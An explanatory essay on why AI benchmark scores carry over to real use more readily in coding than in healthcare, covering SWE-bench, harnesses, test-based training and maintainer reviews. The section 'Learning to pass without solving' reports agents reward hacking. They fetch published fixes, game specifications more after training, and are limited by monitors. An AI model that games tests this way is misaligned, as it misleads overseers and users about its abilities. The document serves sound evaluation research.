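# Why AI benchmark results carry over to real use better in software than in healthcare

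## What does it mean for a benchmark result to carry over to real use?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to measure and compare AI systems. Many current benchmarks test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text or computer code in reply to written requests. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the method, which became common in the late 1980s, to DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. After funding years of ambitious promises about artificial intelligence, DARPA needed a way to tell whether researchers were making progress. It gave them concrete problems and public data for building their models, then scored the models on other data. Organizations now also use benchmark scores to decide which AI systems to buy and use, according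 to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026).

To carry over to real use, a benchmark score has to indicate something about deployment, which means the use of a system by its real users for its real purpose. Transfer is the degree to which a benchmark result holds in deployment.

Suppose a login page lets visitors in when they leave the password field empty. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses a similar example in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026). The AI system receives a copy of the code and an instruction to repair it. It works in a sandbox, a closed copy of the working environment where it can edit, run and even break the program without affecting anyone outside. A grader is whatever decides whether an answer counts as right. Here it consists of short test programs that submit an empty password and a missing one and check that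 the page rejects both. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, works this way with real problem reports from popular projects in the Python programming language. A solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others. In deployment, the same system would repair a company's own login page, and customers would use the result.

For a clinical example, suppose a doctor writes a vignette, a short description of an invented patient. The patient is 20 and has a fever, no appetite, and pain that began around the navel and moved to the lower right abdomen. The model has to name the condition and choose a disposition, meaning what to do about the symptoms, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The grader compares its reply with the doctor's answer key, which lists appendicitis and a trip to the emergency department. In real use, a student types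 at midnight that her stomach hurts and asks whether it could be something she ate. She doesn't mention a fever because she hasn't taken her temperature. The model may not ask about it, and even if it tells her to go to the hospital, she may go back to bed instead.

### The claim about coding and healthcare

The contrast between coding and healthcare comes from *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, a May 2026 position paper by Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues. They focus on healthcare and discuss coding for comparison, in response to the objection that benchmarks produced much of machine learning's success over several decades, so healthcare should be no different.

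The objection has considerable support. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems sets out the scientific case for benchmarks. He grants nearly every standard complaint about them but still concludes that competition on leaderboards has been the main way the field advances. ImageNet, a benchmark for recognizing what is in a photograph, supported steady improvements for nearly a decade under intense competition.

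Raman and colleagues reply that "in sandboxable domains such as coding, evaluations are representative of deployment". A domain is sandboxable when a test environment can reproduce its inputs, actions and results closely enough to stand in for real use. They argue that healthcare is not sandboxable because its results depend on how patients behave, which a benchmark can hardly capture in full. A benchmark is also fixed at one moment, while patients and physicians vary by place and change over time. Raman and colleagues expect finance and law to resemble healthcare because decisions there also involve real people or markets.

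That reply is four sentences long, and the paper's only other remark on coding is a phrase in its introduction that cites two Anthropic product pages. *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* announces a model and a coding tool. It includes a chart of SWE-bench Verified scores, praise from customers, and the company's statement that in early testing the tool finished in a single pass tasks that normally take 45 minutes or more by hand. *Claude Cowork* advertises an assistant for office work to people who do not program. Neither page contains a study of whether higher benchmark scores went together with better results for users. The healthcare half of the contrast is based on published studies with health workers and members of the public, while the software half is closer to a common assumption among people who build these systems and needs testing just as much.

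Draft guidance on automated benchmarks, published in January 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, gives some independent support for the general direction of this argument. According to Smith, the draft says these benchmarks work best for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less well where a human takes part. But these criteria apply to tasks rather than whole fields, and any one field contains many kinds of tasks.

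### The gap as a formula

Raman and colleagues define the evaluation–deployment gap as

R_D(f) − R_B(f)

Here f is the AI system, R is its performance under one fixed scoring rule, B is the benchmark and D is deployment. If higher scores are better, a system that scores 80% on the benchmark and 60% in deployment has a gap of −20 percentage points.

A benchmark score is an average over a sample of cases. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together justify treating it as an estimate of performance on new cases of the same kind: the test cases must be independent of the models (which rules out training on them), they must be drawn independently from a single population, and there must be enough of them. These conditions support conclusions only about new cases from that population. Conclusions about a different population, such as students typing at midnight, require further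 assumptions and evidence for them.

The subtraction also only works if both terms measure the same thing. In the clinical example, R_B is how often the model gives the right answer, while R_D might be how often the patient ends up with it. Both are at least percentages of correct answers. For the login page, R_B is the share of tests passed, but the company may care about engineers' hours saved or break-ins avoided, and neither can be subtracted from a share of tests. The formula is therefore often more useful for organizing the question than for calculating the difference.

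Raman and colleagues then write the gap as a sum of contributions, one for each assumption that fails in deployment. They call this approximate because the size of each contribution depends on the order in which the changes are made. Suppose that vague patient wording alone lowers the score by ten points, that a long conversation alone also lowers it by ten, and that the two together lower it by only fifteen, because follow-up questions recover some of the missing details. The analyst would then attribute ten points to whichever change is made first and five to the other.

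### Four things that can carry over

The gap formula concerns the level of a score, but people who consult benchmarks often need something else. A buyer choosing between two systems needs their ranking to hold in real use. Someone forecasting the effects of AI needs the rate of progress to hold, so that a 20-point gain on the benchmark means a comparable gain in use. A hospital deciding whether to adopt any system at all needs to know how much it would improve on working without AI.

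These can easily differ, as an invented example shows. Suppose people working without AI get 65 out of 100 jobs right, both on the benchmark and in real use, and a newer AI system replaces an older one. The benchmark tests each system alone, while the real-use figures are for people working with it.

| Invented case | Benchmark score, older → newer | Jobs right in real use, older → newer | Carries over | Fails |
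|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 → 80 | 40 → 60 | Ranking, rate of progress | Level, benefit |
| 2 | 60 → 80 | 67 → 70 | Ranking, some benefit | Level, rate of progress |
| 3 | 80 → 82 | 81 → 79 | Level (within 3 points), benefit | Ranking, rate of progress |

In case 1, the benchmark tracks improvement perfectly, but people would still do better without AI, scoring 65 instead of 60. In case 2, the newer system helps, but a 20-point gain on the benchmark yields only a three-point gain in real use. In case 3, the scores are nearly right, yet a buyer who relied on them would choose the wrong system.

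The difference between two systems in deployment equals their difference on the benchmark plus the difference between their gaps. In case 1, both systems have a gap of −20, so the gaps cancel and the 20-point advance on the benchmark is also a 20-point advance in deployment. A large gap doesn't affect rankings or measured progress if it is about the same for every system, but even a small gap that differs between systems can reverse a ranking when the benchmark scores are close. The benefit over working without AI depends on how well people do unaided, which the formula doesn't include.

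In image recognition, there is good evidence that model rankings carry over to other datasets better than accuracy scores do. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay describes ImageNot, a dataset that researchers designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible while matching its size. They trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch and found the same ranking as on ImageNet, although accuracy scores generally do not replicate even between similar datasets.

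Language models have weakened this regularity. Zhang (2026) reports a comparison of 61 language models on 24 benchmarks that measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.52, which means that, ties aside, two benchmarks put roughly one pair of models in four in opposite orders. The underlying paper, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, found strong disagreement even among benchmarks meant to capture similar tasks. This is partly because some models have met more material resembling the test during training. The rankings agreed once the researchers had trained every model on the same task data before testing it. These results don't measure deployment directly, but when two benchmarks put two models in opposite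 orders, at most one benchmark can match the order in any given real use.

Of the four, benefit is the hardest to predict from a score alone. *Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI* (2026) points out that many health AI systems with strong accuracy on past data have failed in practice, while others with modest benchmark results have brought meaningful clinical benefits.

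### Task assumptions and outcome assumptions

Raman and colleagues trace the gap between benchmark results and real use to unstated assumptions made by the benchmark's designers. They sort these assumptions by the data needed to check them.

A task assumption is an assumption that the benchmark's questions and conversations resemble those in deployment. One example from the vignette above is that patients describe their symptoms the way a doctor would. A researcher can check this by collecting messages from real patients and comparing them with the benchmark's. In the paper's formal version, the benchmark and the deployment setting each produce a distribution of prompts and responses, and a task assumption is one that researchers can check with a statistical test of whether the two distributions are equal.

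An outcome assumption is an assumption that the performance a benchmark measures tracks what people then decide and what happens to them. The vignette also contains one, that a patient will go to the hospital if the model tells them to. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues observe in *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (2026), a plain-language account of their argument, that a correct diagnosis of appendicitis is worth no more than a wrong one if the patient dismisses it.

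Another common outcome assumption is that a proxy outcome, such as a reviewer's rating, reflects the result that matters, such as a patient's recovery. Raman and colleagues cite a study in which health workers liked notes written with a language model's help, but that help did not make them better at testing the patients who needed tests.

Benchmark designers can fix a failed task assumption by replacing the doctor's tidy paragraph with messages from real patients and letting the conversation run over several turns. This doesn't work for outcome assumptions. If two students have word-for-word the same conversation with the model, and one then goes to the hospital while the other goes to sleep, any grader that works from the conversation has to give both the same score. Only data on what people did afterward can separate them, and collecting it means observing real people, ideally in a randomized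 trial. When Raman and colleagues applied the scheme to one such trial with members of the public, they attributed about half of the gap to each kind of assumption.

The barrier is not absolute. The paper allows that scoring the model's advice would be a fair substitute for scoring the outcome if a study found that nearly all patients follow that advice. It also acknowledges that the two categories are the ends of a spectrum and that some assumptions need both kinds of data.

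Two older terms from the theory of psychological testing describe some of the same ideas. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure, and external validity is the degree to which a result holds in other settings. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both with a model that does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Construct validity concerns whether those problems capture mathematical reasoning, and external validity concerns whether the model can also solve textbook algebra in a different format. Raman and colleagues loosely pair task assumptions with construct validity and outcome assumptions with external validity. The pairing is rough because a switch from doctors' wording to patients' wording violates a task assumption, yet it is a change of setting, which would normally count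 against external validity.

Benchmark designers often do not examine these matters. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles introducing them offered any evidence of construct validity. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. The review's example of such a task is a programming one, writing a correct database query from a request in ordinary language.

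Software also has outcome assumptions. For the login page, the assumption is that a repair that passes the tests also keeps intruders out, and that the company's engineers would accept it. The claim that coding evaluations represent deployment takes such assumptions for granted.

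## Why can software work be reproduced in a test environment?

Repairing the login page is a simplified version of a task from SWE-bench, the larger collection from which SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) draws its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. Users report a bug or ask for a feature in a post called an issue. A programmer can respond with a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official version.

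Jimenez and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and selected the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each fix, and kept the 2,294 tasks in which the code installed and at least one test went from failing to passing.

### One task, step by step

Suppose the login page belongs to one of these projects. Years ago a user reported that it accepts an empty password, and a programmer submitted a repair along with new tests, which the maintainers merged. The benchmark's designers split that pull request in two. The repair becomes a reference solution and the tests become the grader, and the model sees neither. The task then runs as follows:

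1. Git, a program that keeps every saved version of the code, restores the project to the version just before the repair. Programmers call a saved version a commit.
2. The model receives the text of the issue and the whole project. In SWE-bench the text averages 195 words and the project about 438,000 lines of code.
3. The model works as an agent, which means that it acts, looks at the result and then chooses its next action. It types commands into a shell to search the files and reproduce the bug, and it changes the code with an editor. It can also write and run tests of its own.
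4. The agent submits a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove. The programmers' own repairs changed 33 lines on average.
5. The grader takes a fresh copy of the old version, adds the hidden tests, applies the patch and runs the tests.

In the original experiments, which had no third step, each model received a selection of files and wrote its patch in a single reply. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Three years later, Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent on 391 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and it solved 93% to 95% of them. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because SWE-bench Verified leaves out tasks that reviewers found unclear or unfair.

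The scoring rule uses two lists of tests. Fail-to-pass tests failed on the old code and passed after the programmer's repair. Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the repair. A task counts as solved only if every test on both lists passes, and a missing test counts as a failure. The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks solved.

For the login page, the tests that submit an empty or missing password are fail-to-pass, and a test that the correct password still works is pass-to-pass. A patch that locks everyone out would satisfy the first list and fail the second. In SWE-bench, a median of 51 tests per task guard existing behavior in this way. They come only from the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can still break another part of the project unnoticed, as Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*

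### Four properties that make the work sandboxable

Software work can be reproduced in a test environment because a computer can copy the exact state of the work, the inputs are recorded files and text, a check returns a result within minutes, and anyone can undo a failure and try again. Each property contributes differently to how well benchmark results carry over to real use.

Software can be copied exactly, so a test can give the agent the same code the programmer faced instead of a description that might leave something out. The copy usually comes in a container, a package that holds the code and the other software it needs to run. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes a container used for training that includes a terminal for typing commands, a file system and the project's code. Every model starts from an identical copy, so a difference in scores can't be due to one model having received easier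 cases.

Some software is harder to copy. Liu and Han had to drop eight of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because grading them requires a public web service. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), which describes an automated system for turning projects into sandboxes, excludes projects that need outside services, network access, a graphical interface or special hardware. A payment page that relies on a bank's live system would therefore be a poor candidate, even though the same site's login page is a good one. Small differences between the agent's setup and the grader's can also cause failures. In tests for *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), two agent programs and the grader used different copies of Node, which runs JavaScript code. In 13 attempts, the agent rebuilt a component with its own copy and the grader then crashed.

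The inputs are recorded text, so the benchmark can use the message a real user wrote. The task assumption about wording, which was doubtful for the vignette, holds almost automatically for the projects SWE-bench covers. Brand and Denain note that the model receives what a maintainer would see, including any fix the user suggested.

But the text may not contain everything a maintainer knows. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, notes that the intent behind a change may depend on offline discussions, project conventions and maintainers' expectations. SWE-bench Verified also covers a narrow range of work. Brand and Denain report that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of its tasks in under an hour, and that nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django. A 95% score is therefore good evidence that a model can make small, clearly described repairs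 in well-known Python code, but much weaker evidence that it can design a new system.

Because software tests run quickly, a test environment can measure part of the real outcome. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) timed 3,699 attempts at coding tasks in *LEGO-RL*. The median attempt took about 13 minutes, including four seconds for the final tests, although one test run in a hundred took more than 15 minutes. The tests check what the repaired program does, and a developer who ran them on the same patch would normally see the same result. In the appendicitis case, the outcome depends on what the student does over the next few hours, which no quick check can measure. Quick tests can't measure slower results in software either, such as whether the next programmer will find the code easy to change.

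Being able to undo and repeat an attempt mainly helps researchers rank models. Liu and Han reran the same models on the same tasks with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, a median of 13% of outcomes flipped between two such runs, so a single run can easily put two similar models in the wrong order. Researchers can measure this variation and average it out because they lose only computing time when a sandbox is ruined. Failure often does little harm in deployment as well, since a developer can discard a bad patch before anyone uses it. Once the code reaches customers, though, a failure can do harm that reverting the code won't undo, such as letting an intruder copy data through a faulty login page.

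### The same tools, but not always the same harness

The test also resembles deployment because coding agents work in much the same way in both. For example, developers use Claude Code on their own projects, and Liu and Han ran the same product on their benchmark tasks. In both settings, the model searches files, runs commands, edits code and reads error messages.

Real projects also use tests to decide what to accept. Many teams automatically run the project's tests on every proposed change before a person reviews it. Programmers wrote SWE-bench's hidden tests to protect their own projects, and maintainers merged them. The code would therefore face these tests in real use, though maintainers also reject some code that passes.

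The harness, the program that surrounds the model, can differ between the test and real use. It supplies the standing instructions and tools, and selects what to keep when the record of the work grows too long for the model to read at once. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) points out that most benchmark harnesses are minimal, while developers add instruction files, extensions and private code that the model has never seen.

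Older comparisons suggested that the harness has a large effect on scores. Brand and Denain concluded in 2025 that it affected scores as much as the model did, citing a rise from 62.3% to 70.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a custom harness. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists Claude Sonnet 4 at 64.9% in a minimal harness and 72.7% in its maker's own. For Gemini 3 Pro, a later model, the gap is smaller, with 74.2% in the minimal harness and 76.2% in its maker's own. These scores come from different sources and were not all produced under the same conditions.

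Liu and Han's experiment is better controlled. They ran seven models in three harnesses on the same tasks and compared the differences with those between repeated runs. No harness was best overall. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered 13% of outcomes, the same share as rerunning the test, while changing the model altered 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than five points in eight of twelve comparisons. Two other studies from autumn 2026 had similar results. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the choice of task explained 32% of the variation in outcomes, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* tested four models in three fuller harnesses, and none raised any model's pass rate above its rate in a minimal harness.

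The large effects that remain seem to arise when a harness hinders the model. One Qwen model scored eight to nine points lower in the OpenCode harness, probably because OpenCode did not let it continue replies that hit a length limit. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) severely restricted how much text a model could read at once. A harness that shortened old results and intervened when the work stalled raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169.

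Changing the harness can reverse a ranking. On Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 in each of two runs with OpenCode, while HY4-Preview solved 21 and 24. In a minimal harness, DeepSeek solved only 21 and 20, while HY4-Preview solved 26 and 24. With so few tasks, some of this difference may be chance. A buyer comparing two models with similar scores should still test them in the harness the company will use. None of these experiments included a company's private code and instructions, so they don't show how much the differences Microsoft describes would matter.

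### How the test can also train the model

Executable tests can help train a model as well as measure its skill. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned a reward, and a test program can give the rewards automatically. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the recent improvement in coding agents to reinforcement learning.

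Du and colleagues had a model attempt each task eight times. An attempt earned 1 if the tests passed and 0 if they did not. The training program then compared each attempt with the others on the same task:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of the eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each successful attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failed one about −0.6. Training makes the commands and edits in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. In Du and colleagues' unscreened pool, a model failed every attempt on 73% of the tasks and passed every attempt on 13%, and training on a random sample from the pool brought no improvement. Training worked when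 they chose tasks that the model solved only some of the time.

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) uses a reward closer to a maintainer's priorities. The reward is the fraction of new requirements the agent meets, or 0 if its changes make a test of existing behavior fail. An agent that meets 3 of 12 requirements without breaking anything gets 0.25, while an agent that meets all 12 but breaks one old feature gets 0.

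This connection between measuring and training is a large part of why coding scores and coding ability can rise together. A developer who wants a higher score can have the model practice thousands of times on the same work the benchmark measures, with a real program reacting to every attempt. A medical model can also train against the vignette's answer key. That would make it better at naming appendicitis but give it no practice with a student who leaves out her fever or ignores the advice.

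The supply of practice tasks has grown quickly. SWE-Gym, an early collection that researchers configured by hand, had about 2,400 tasks, according to *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026). *daVinci-Env* (2026) offers 45,320 tasks from more than 12,800 projects. *Change2Task* (2026) puts the cost of building that collection at about $891,000, or roughly $20 per task.

*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection, with 807,693 tasks from 52,960 projects in many programming languages. A model builds each sandbox and writes its grading script, which must fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code. A second check rejects scripts that search the files for the expected text without running the program. *From Repositories to Training Environments* goes beyond repairs, with 10,159 tasks in which the agent must build a whole project from a written description.

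The table gives the reported effects on tasks the models had not trained on. The first three studies used reinforcement learning. In the last study, the researchers collected a stronger model's attempts, removed those that scored poorly on the tests, and trained a smaller model to imitate the rest.

| Study | Tested on | Score before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Repairs in several languages (SWE-bench Multilingual) | about 32 → 42 |
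| Du and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, in three harnesses | 64.0 → 70.4; 62.4 → 68.2; 57.2 → 66.6 |
| Mehta and colleagues | Harder repairs (SWE-Bench Pro) | 60.1 → 64.8 |
| | Command-line jobs (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 67.4 → 82.0 |
| | Building complete systems (SWE-Marathon, 20 tasks) | 5 → 25 |
| *From Repositories to Training Environments* | Building whole projects (NL2Repo-Bench) | 23.8 → 46.4 |
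| | SWE-bench Verified | 65.8 → 72.2 |
| | SWE-bench Multilingual | 59.7 → 61.0 |

The results from Mehta and colleagues are the most informative about transfer. They trained a model on only 1,700 tasks and saw gains on all six outside benchmarks they tried, including in two harnesses the model had never used in training. They also chose in advance which version of the model to test, whereas Chen and colleagues and Du and colleagues report the highest score reached during training, which makes their gains look slightly larger. However, Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, one of their benchmarks, are broken.

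The skills the models learned also seem useful outside a benchmark. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, the agent went from rereading a file after editing it in 74% of attempts to doing so in 98%, and the number of files it looked at before its first edit roughly doubled. Mehta and colleagues found that most of their original model's failures on one benchmark were near misses. The median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. On tasks that only the trained model solved, it was better than the original at covering the whole request and keeping old features intact.

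But ability grows fastest on work that resembles the training tasks. In *From Repositories to Training Environments*, the model had practiced building whole projects, and it gained 22.6 points on that kind of task but an average of about five points on the other four benchmarks. A benchmark that closely matches what developers train models on can therefore exaggerate the rate of progress elsewhere. Microsoft suspects this is happening with public leaderboards, but gives no measurements. All the gains in the table were measured in other sandboxes, so they show that ability transfers between tests, but not yet that it transfers to a company's own work.

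### Learning to pass without solving

The reward depends only on whether the tests pass. An agent that copies the published repair, or writes code that handles only the cases it expects the tests to check, gets the same reward as one that understood the bug, so training makes these shortcuts more likely too. Researchers call this reward hacking. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes agents that earned the reward by obtaining existing solutions instead of working out the repair from the bug report. Models also take shortcuts during ordinary testing. When Liu and Han gave DeepSeek and Qwen models web access in early runs, the models fetched the published repair in 71% of attempts, and the researchers had to discard the results.

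Training may also lead models to exploit loopholes in other kinds of work. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning. In settings that differed from the training, the later model in each pair exploited loopholes more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%.

Developers can limit an agent's use of shortcuts by cutting off the network, hiding the project's later history and monitoring how the agent reaches its answer. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team added a task-quality check and a monitor for suspicious behavior. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the rate of tasks solved through shortcuts fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the rate solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both rates are shares of the same attempts, the overall pass rate fell from about 69% to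 61%, so the benchmark score alone would have made the model look worse even though it solved more tasks legitimately.

Code can also pass the visible tests without cheating and still not meet its specification. *SpecBench* (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks with some tests visible and others hidden. Scores on the visible tests substantially overstated how well the programs met their specifications, especially on longer tasks. Deliberate exploits explained some of this overstatement, but a more common cause was that features failed when they had to work together.

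## Does code that passes the tests meet the standard of real projects?

Maintainers check more than whether a patch passes the tests. They may also consider whether the new code belongs in that file, whether it follows the project's conventions, and whether another programmer will understand it later. SWE-bench's score doesn't measure any of this, so maintainers would have to review the passing patches to determine how many a real project would accept.

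In March 2026, METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, had four active maintainers review 296 patches from five models. The oldest model was from mid-2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and the newest from late 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5). The maintainers came from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from Sphinx, which produces documentation, and pytest, which runs tests. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

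### How METR compared maintainers with the tests

METR uploaded each patch to a private GitHub copy of the project, restored to its state at the time of the issue. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written the patch. They accepted it or requested changes, much as they normally would, and gave the main reason for each rejection. As allowances for the models, METR deleted leftover debugging files and told the maintainers not to object if a patch lacked its own tests.

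For the main comparison, the maintainers saw only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR counted the rest as rejected. That would be unfair if the tests often failed good code, but when the maintainers checked 31 failing patches for 27 tasks, they found valid patches for only one task.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent either. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 patches by human programmers, all of which the projects had merged in the past. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, although on average they judged these patches to be about 90% of the way to an acceptable state. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by the human one:

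adjusted acceptance rate = acceptance rate for the model / acceptance rate for human patches

Suppose a model passes the tests on 74% of the tasks and maintainers would accept its patches on 34%. Its adjusted acceptance rate is 34 / 68 = 50%. The test score needs no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests. The adjustment therefore narrows the gap between the test score and the acceptance rate from 40 points to 24.

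METR found that the adjusted acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7 points), compared with 34.9 points before the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

The adjustment treats every rejection of a human patch as noise. If some maintainers approved a patch because they recognized it from their project's history, the baseline is too high and the adjusted gap is somewhat too large. The gap ranged from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so the larger gap there may reflect that person's standards rather than the project's.

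### Why maintainers refused passing patches

METR's reviewers sorted most of their refusals into three groups. In the login page example, a patch has poor code quality if it repeats the same password check in three places or ignores the project's style. It breaks other code if it blocks empty passwords but stops the password-reset page from working. It fails at its core function if it rejects an empty password but still admits a visitor who types a single space.

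Poor code quality is the mildest of these problems. METR thinks better instructions could resolve many such rejections, since a model may be able to follow a project's style rules once it has seen them. But according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, a meaningful share of the rejections concerned core functionality, meaning the code passed the tests but did not solve the user's problem.

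The mix of failures differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests and failed at their core function. Claude 4 Opus had only a slightly higher acceptance rate than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but fewer of its patches failed the tests and more passed them with poor code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models.

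The models had one attempt at each patch and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the patch after reading the maintainer's comments. The reviewers also worked without the projects' usual automated checks, and the issues were years old. METR therefore claims only that someone who reads a 60% score as "resolves 60% of real issues" will overestimate how useful the agent is without further help, not that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

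### Did accepted work improve as fast as the scores?

METR also estimated that the adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but with a standard error of 5.5 points, the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The estimate also depends on which models and projects are included. When METR left out GPT-5, which did not have the top score at its release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, acceptance rose faster than the test score.

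METR estimated the task length, measured by how long a person would take, at which a model has an even chance of success. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and eight minutes when it meant acceptance by the maintainers. Most tasks in SWE-bench Verified are short, so both estimates involve some extrapolation, and METR draws no firm conclusion from them about the trend.

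Five models are too few to support the conclusion of a blog post, *Are LLMs not getting better*, that models had not become better programmers for over a year. The post fitted several curves to the acceptance rates and found that a flat line predicted them better than a rising one, with an average squared error of 0.0100 against 0.0129. With so little data, a simple curve can easily predict best even when the true trend is upward. The data also stop before the models of 2026.

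### Newer models and stricter graders

Later studies cover newer models but use other methods. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 6,728 patches from 18 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. In one check, its metric flagged 3,753 of 14,591 pieces of code as unneeded. About 43% of the flagged pieces were outside the parts of the program that the original programmers had changed. The others added behavior nobody had asked for or safeguards that could never take effect. Maintainers might still accept some of these patches, but each unneeded edit gives them more code to review and maintain.

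Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has tried to turn maintainers' standards into a benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. The developers marked some criteria as blockers, meaning they would refuse a patch that failed one. Such a patch scores zero, and any other patch scores the weighted share of all criteria it meets. Tests check behavior, other programs check that the patch changes only what it should, and a language model judges style and design.

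One task is to write a single function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so the code would pass an ordinary test. But if a programmer later changes where the function sends its warnings, only the first line will go to the new place. The maintainer had made this a blocker, meaning a flaw that must be fixed before the code is accepted.

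In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on the main set of 100 tasks, at 34.3%. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6% on a revised version, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). The versions differ, so the 20-point difference isn't an exact measure of progress, but it suggests that models were still improving by maintainers' standards. The same announcement introduced a harder benchmark with larger changes and more blockers, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%.

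These scores don't estimate how many patches real projects would merge. In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviews found faults in the merged code. FrontierCode's standard may therefore be stricter than the one maintainers usually apply. Similarly, METR's reviewers rejected about a third of the code their own projects had once accepted.

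Passing the tests is better evidence that a security flaw has been fixed when the tests are stronger. A common check is to repeat the original attack and see whether the program still crashes. In *PatchBench* (2026), 83.1% of the agents' patches passed that check, but the agents solved only 45.3% of the tasks when the patched program also had to resist further attacks and keep working properly. The gap was much smaller in *SecProbe* (2026), where a security expert judged eight of 100 patches that had passed its tests to be incomplete. The expert assessed only completeness, so a maintainer might still have rejected some of the other 92 for their style or design.

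Merge rates on GitHub look more favorable. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that projects had merged 71.48% of 33,596 pull requests by coding agents. But a merge is often weaker evidence of the quality of an agent's code than acceptance by METR's reviewers. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites earlier findings that nearly half of merged pull requests from Claude Code needed human revision first and that most AI-generated pull requests receive no human review. In the sample in Hua's *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), developers had merged 95% of the pull requests themselves.

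### OpenAI's audits of two benchmarks

METR asked whether maintainers agreed with the benchmark's tests, while OpenAI examined the tasks themselves. OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and keeping 500 that seemed clear and fair. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures.

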